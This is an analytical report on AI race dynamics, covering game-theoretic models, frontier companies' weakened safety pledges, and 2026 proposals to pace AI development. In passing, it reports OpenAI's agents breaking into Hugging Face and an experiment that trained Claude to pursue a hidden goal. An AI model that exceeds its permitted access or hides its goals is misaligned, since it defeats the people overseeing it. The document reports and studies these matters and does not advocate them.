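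Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much a race changes the speed and risk of AI development. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

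The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the strength of competition that would make companies race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition would make them race that fast. The figures are best read as an illustration of how large the gap between racing and cooperating could be, not as a forecast.

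The comparisons between policies are more useful. If every company had to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power but could still choose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. But if all the companies published their findings immediately, they would slow to the cooperative pace, because nobody could get ahead. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some results private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

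### Rivalry between states

States can't sue each other for damages as easily as customers can sue a company, and no government can make them all follow a rule. They may also care more than companies do about losing. Much of the debate is about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it's a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma.

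Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, showed that either can be right, depending on how bad losing control of the AI would be, how much the winner gains, how far apart the two states are, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and found four possible situations.

| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
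|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be so bad that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure the other would |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | The leader fears disaster, but the other sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing more than disaster, especially when they are nearly level |

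Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards a stable pause, because open letters and opinion polls suggest people increasingly fear losing control of AI. This is rather weak evidence, since a government's decision depends on what its leaders believe. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, their model shows that a government can have selfish reasons to stop.

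Models of competition differ on whether danger rises or falls when the weaker state catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with publicly known abilities, the race is most dangerous when the teams are level. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, implies that when two states are very hostile and fairly close, the one behind will gamble on an unsafe technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The two models therefore have opposite implications for whether a government should help or hinder its rival.

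Most of these models also include only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as identical competitors, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may be competing too.

### How talk of a race can start one

If the second table describes the situation, people can start a race by convincing others that one is already under way. A company that is 85% sure its rival will take care will take care too, since it needs to be only 78% sure. If speeches about an unavoidable race lower its confidence to 70%, it will rush. Once its rival notices and rushes too, the race will seem to have been unavoidable.

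The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. The American government still built hundreds more missiles.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of having one. They worried that either could encourage people to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They saw evidence of a real race, since companies were already competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further, arguing that the perception of a race was a greater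 danger to each country than falling behind.

Such talk has since become official. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that the American government's AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. It also notes that OpenAI has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. A company may believe this argument, but it would also save money if the government accepted it.

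*Against racing to AGI* expressed doubt in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and advised the United States not to provoke it. Roussel and colleagues, however, note that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. An American official could easily mistake that company's plan for national policy.

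Nobody has measured how much talk of a race changes what developers do, so the claim that it makes them less careful is plausible but unproven. Avoiding the word "race" wouldn't remove the commercial prize, which is enough on its own to produce the situation in the first table. It may also be hard to persuade people to agree on common rules without telling them that they are competing dangerously.

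### What a norm would have to change

A guideline for the field that only asks developers to take care does not change what A and B do in the first table. They already agree that they would be better off if both took care, but they rush anyway. A guideline can help only if it changes what they gain and lose, how much they mind a rival's success, or what they believe about each other.

Suppose a company known to have rushed loses some of its best staff and customers. If this loss is worth 10 units, the company will still rush, because it can expect 60 instead of 50. A loss of more than 20 makes mutual care stable, and one of more than 35 makes care the better choice even if the rival rushes. A norm that only mildly embarrasses offenders may therefore have no effect, while one a few times stronger could change everyone's behaviour. Intrinsic measures can work the same way. If A's managers minded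 causing a disaster as much as losing 67 units, they would no longer want to rush against a careful rival.

Companies could reduce enmity by sharing the benefits of success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams and *e* = 1, if the winner has to give the loser a third of the prize, the loser gets half as much as the winner. This has the same effect as lowering *e* to 0.5, and both teams choose complete safety. But sharing profits could well break competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from making deals that hurt their customers. An agreement on how to test systems is easier to defend, because companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

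Norms can change beliefs only if people can tell who is following them, which is hard with a rule as vague as the Asilomar principle against cutting corners. If a more specific rule raised A's confidence that B will take care from 70% to 80%, A would take care in the situation shown in the second table, and B would have more reason to do the same.

Outside enforcement seems to help. Askell and colleagues compared two programmes in which industries regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's programme, which inspects power stations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations of people choosing which AI systems to use. Selfish systems had the greatest advantage without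 regulation, even though other systems would have benefited both their users and society. The researchers found policies that let users gain without making everyone else worse off, but people in the simulations would not have adopted them without outside regulation.

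## Company promises and calls to slow down together

A company can try to escape the race by making a unilateral commitment, a promise to hold back whatever its rivals do. Such a promise is easy to keep when the dangerous technology is years away, but much harder when a rival is a few weeks behind. Companies are therefore likely to make these promises early and soften them later, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all done roughly that.

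### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

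OpenAI's promise is much more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, but it leaves the difficult judgments to OpenAI. Suppose its leaders give a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and themselves 65%. They can say the rival isn't ahead, so the promise doesn't apply. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, they could nearly always say this sincerely.

In 2023 OpenAI cited the clause as a safeguard against racing, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It also cited a limit on what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and any return above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI wrote that without such a cap it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous.

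OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests with a stated mission. In December 2024, it had said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained conditions, including that directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. Directors therefore have legal grounds for delaying a dangerous model, but investors now have more to gain from its release.

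OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission. In its tax returns, it used to write that it wanted AI that "safely benefits humanity" and that it was not constrained by a need for financial return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version mentions only ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the loss of "safely" with the restructuring. The end of the profit cap matters more than the missing word. The new sentence closely follows one in the 2018 charter, so the loss of "safely" is weak evidence that the company's aims changed.

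In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out its charter's promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that it is now "a much larger force in the world". The same month Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. A promise to help one leading project finish first fits badly with that view. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

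### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its promise under pressure from its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's software to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

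In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that they believed democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. An engineer who refused to work on a targeting system could once have cited the list, but would now have to argue that the system breaks international law, which many weapons do not.

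Hassabis and Manyika's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if armies are going to use AI anyway, people in democracies may reasonably want their own armies to have good systems. But the same argument was available when Google made its pledge in 2018, since China had already announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. AI was much less useful to armies then, so Google gave up less by making the promise.

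Other companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report on companies that once broadly prohibited military work and now accept it.

### Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 after disagreements that included how OpenAI released and sold its models. Their best-known promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic said the policy would make it pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The promise applied even if its competitors kept training.

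In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral part. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), under the new policy the company will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The company also promises public risk reports every three to six months, and safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, denied that this was a U-turn.

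The reason is serious, because a lone pause gains little time. But Anthropic already knew this in 2023. A promise to pause whatever others do is valuable because people can count on it, and they can't if the company withdraws it when competition gets harder. The new condition could also fail in a close race. If three companies are nearly level and each promises to slow down only when it leads, each could believe that another is slightly ahead, and then none would slow down.

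*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter article, describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the old policy had never been very good. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she criticises Anthropic for concentrating on future catastrophes instead of harm from existing chatbots, which people have used to commit fraud and create malware.

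That same month, Anthropic kept a different promise at considerable cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, the company had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and its model Claude already ran in classified settings. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department (newly renamed the Department of War), demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

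Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that mass surveillance at home is incompatible with democratic values. The department argued that the law and the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a weapon. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

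OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms even though the military still had a supplier. Anthropic sued, and The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that the legal battle was still going on in November.

The two decisions had different consequences, which makes them easier to reconcile. The contract was worth less than 1% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, although the supply-chain label threatened much more of its business. Anthropic could refuse without building weaker models than its rivals, but it could not have paused indefinitely without doing so, and it gave up the promise to pause.

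### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders think that a careful company does more good by building the most capable models than by refusing to. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends on how its developers build it.
3. A company at the frontier can make AI safer in ways that outsiders can't.
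4. The good it does this way outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race.
5. Competition won't make it stop being careful.

If all five are true, the company should stay at the frontier. OpenAI made a similar argument in its charter, writing that it had to be on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

The first premise is probably true of any single company, but less obviously true of all the careful people together. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of expert researchers. Amodei (2026) defends the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that developers' choices affect the chance of disaster, so it isn't fixed as it would be in a roll of dice. Developers choose how carefully to train a model, how closely to inspect it, and whether to hold it back. Few people would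 deny this, but some think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, however careful developers are.

For the third premise, Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need access to advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes researchers there who trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, to test whether standard training would remove it. They couldn't have run this experiment on a model too weak to deceive anyone. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

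There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company can set an example from second place. He also thinks Anthropic's standard of care is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, other companies do limited good by copying it.

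The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out, and the company has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system first if it takes part. Its presence would also change how much risk its rivals take, since they would have another competitor to beat but might copy its precautions.

| Risk if the careful company wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
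|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% | 23.3% |
| 16% | 25% | 22% |

If the company runs a 10% risk, it makes the world safer by taking part unless its presence pushes its rivals' risk above 25%. If competition makes the company less careful and raises its own risk to 16%, that limit falls to 22%. The case for taking part therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, and the changes to company promises since 2018 are a reason to doubt that premise.

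Nobody has measured how much Anthropic affects its rivals' risk. The commentator Liron Shapira thinks the effect is bad because a safety-minded company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

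### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement against the company. The center accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to resist what it called the company's reckless bid for power, presented as serving everyone's good, The National reported.

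The signatories also accuse Anthropic of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and two Nobel laureates. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within about a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

Good evidence supports the charge of racing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher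 who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

The charge about lobbying is less clear. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Exame notes that Anthropic proposed changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. The next year Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires companies to publish their safety practices. The Center's explanation is that Anthropic supports rules it already follows and resists those that would limit its plans.

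Some signatories had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and other signatories want AI to develop faster. The researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he found the text too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that some organisations agreed privately but were afraid of losing funding. His organisation describes Anthropic's leaders as almost the only funders of AI safety work. This seems exaggerated, since other foundations and some governments also pay for it, but a critic who depends on Anthropic's money has a reason to keep quiet.

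Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement. In September, it had responded to Coxon by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. Amodei's essay of 30 November came closest to a reply, though it was not addressed to the signatories. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He had previously said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June.

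Anthropic mostly defends its record by comparing itself with other companies, while the signatories are asking whether anyone should be doing this at all, so both sides could be right. A driver who does 100 where the limit is 50 is more careful than drivers who do 120, but isn't driving safely. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals but still too dangerous, replacing it with one of them would not help, and the remedy would have to apply to every company.

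### Asking everyone to stop

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had already asked all the companies to join a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major company paused. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

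The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for a narrower but potentially much longer halt, a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly wants it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. Stuart Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Developers who expected to prove their systems safe would lose little under such a rule, but the statement left open who would judge whether a consensus existed.

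### What company employees asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by employees of AI companies, makes a more modest request. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops, by agreement or by law. The letter had 1,134 employee signatures on the day it appeared and later reached 1,171.

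The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Society might then need more time to improve security and oversight. But each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

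*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the letter asks the government to make sure a slowdown is possible later, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Suppose the leading companies agreed to use at most 20% of their computing power for automated AI research. Inspectors would need to distinguish that work from ordinary customers' programming, inside data centres full of trade secrets. They would probably be too late if they started working out how to do this only after an emergency began.

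The signatories had unusual power over what they were worried about. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Their explanation for not simply slowing down on their own is that, as in the stag hunt, each would need to be fairly sure the others would slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows about the problem and knows that everyone else knows.

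A public letter can only partly help with this. Each company now knows that its rivals' leading scientists want a way to slow down together, but not whether those rivals would use one, because signing was not a commitment. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, had made this objection in June, after Anthropic said that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. In Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI*, he calls such talk rhetoric and says the company gives up nothing by discussing an option it doesn't plan to take.

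Several signatories expressed their own doubts in personal comments. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might fail to keep up, and that competition between countries would shrink the margin for error. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that the world had to coordinate to survive. Gao seems to have wanted much more than the letter asked for.

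### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

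His plan had three stages. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. He admitted that some of the coordination would be legally difficult without government support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed him, and Altman said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

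In his November essay Amodei set out what an American law should contain:

- Risk assessments: companies would have to assess the dangers of their models and publish the results.
- Outside testing: government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators: independent experts would have access similar to an employee's.
- Power to block: the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.
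- A waiting period: a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

He wanted this to be a minimum that American states could exceed, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz supported most of these ideas but doubted they would have much effect. Companies that dislike a reporting rule can satisfy it with a report that contains little information, and he noted that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use.

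The waiting period would slow development the most. If five generations of models separate today's systems from a dangerous one, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 10 to 15 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. The actual delay would be shorter because companies would certainly find other useful work to do during each wait.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will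 also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's rivals have not stopped and its own staff can use the time to plan a better training run. If the postponement were only three days, it would be about 7% of the six weeks. Even a postponement ten times as long would last only about a month.

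It may still be worthwhile if Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the model, a harm that has little to do with when dangerous capabilities arrive. For that purpose, the better measure is how much security improves.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic decides when the work is finished. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, so the delay wasn't new. But because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, the disclosure is fairly good evidence that the delay is real.

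Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently didn't expect it to cost the company much.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The accord was somewhat surprising, because the president had shown little interest in regulation. Two days earlier, the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

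On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for AI safety measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. During that month, they can check whether a company follows its own rules but not whether those rules are good enough. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the accord is much weaker than Amodei's proposals. But it covers most of the main American developers at once. A company that hires an auditor knows that its rivals have promised to do the same, an assurance Anthropic did not have when it promised to pause.

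### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, calls Anthropic's campaign "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

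Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. Amodei noted in his defence that the main obligations in SB 53 apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. He also argued in August 2026 that people in Silicon Valley treat all regulation as capture, while many others see it as a way to restrain companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Sacks replied that rich industries often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

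Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and the Center for AI Safety thinks it wants too little. Both could be right if Anthropic favours rules that burden its rivals and opposes those that would burden itself. The 60-to-90-day wait is evidence against this explanation, because it would most disadvantage whichever company was improving its models fastest, but a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress supports it. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it, and a month later Amodei opposed broad limits on state laws.

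Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from AI that armies already use to kill people. Attention to one problem doesn't have to come at the expense of the other, since an evaluator inside a company could also examine its military work. But none of the five items in Amodei's list is specifically about military work.

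### Whether China would catch up

According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months and American companies wait 75 days before using each of three generations of models to build the next, they would lose about 7.4 months. That would leave them 1.6 months ahead if Chinese companies keep their pace.

Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat, though, because they learn from American models, sometimes by training their own systems on those models' answers. If they were delayed half as long as American companies, the lead would shrink only to 5.3 months. Amodei wants to protect the lead further by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. He gives three reasons for opposing a full pause: the risk that authoritarian states will build AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that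 companies can build it safely.

These protections make his last stage harder to reach. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials have little reason to join an agreement whose stated purpose is partly to keep China behind. After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they agreed on nothing that would slow development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

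### Checking who has slowed down

Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to detect cheating. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can estimate how fast a company is advancing if it gives them data and lets them interview staff. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Evaluators will also have to decide which research is exempt. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment and security, but some alignment methods also make models more useful, so a company could pass off a good deal of capability research as alignment. Evaluators who can read the experiments might notice this, but no comparable arrangement exists for Chinese companies. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing.

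### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster development argue that delay would deprive people of medical advances, higher living standards and relief from dangerous work. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes this view and names the investor Marc Andreessen as one of its defenders. Amodei also takes this argument seriously, and has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

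If a new generation of models would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, a wait that postponed all of them by 75 days would result in about 20,500 more deaths. With 8.2 billion people in the world, the wait would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 400,000.

That is a tiny reduction, so anyone who thinks the risk is a few per cent can easily justify waiting. The estimate of 20,500 deaths is also probably too high for this kind of delay, because doctors could keep using existing models and new drugs would still need years of trials. But waiting reduces the risk only if people use the time well. If companies spent the 75 days preparing an even larger training run and learned nothing about controlling it, patients would have lost their treatments without any reduction in risk.
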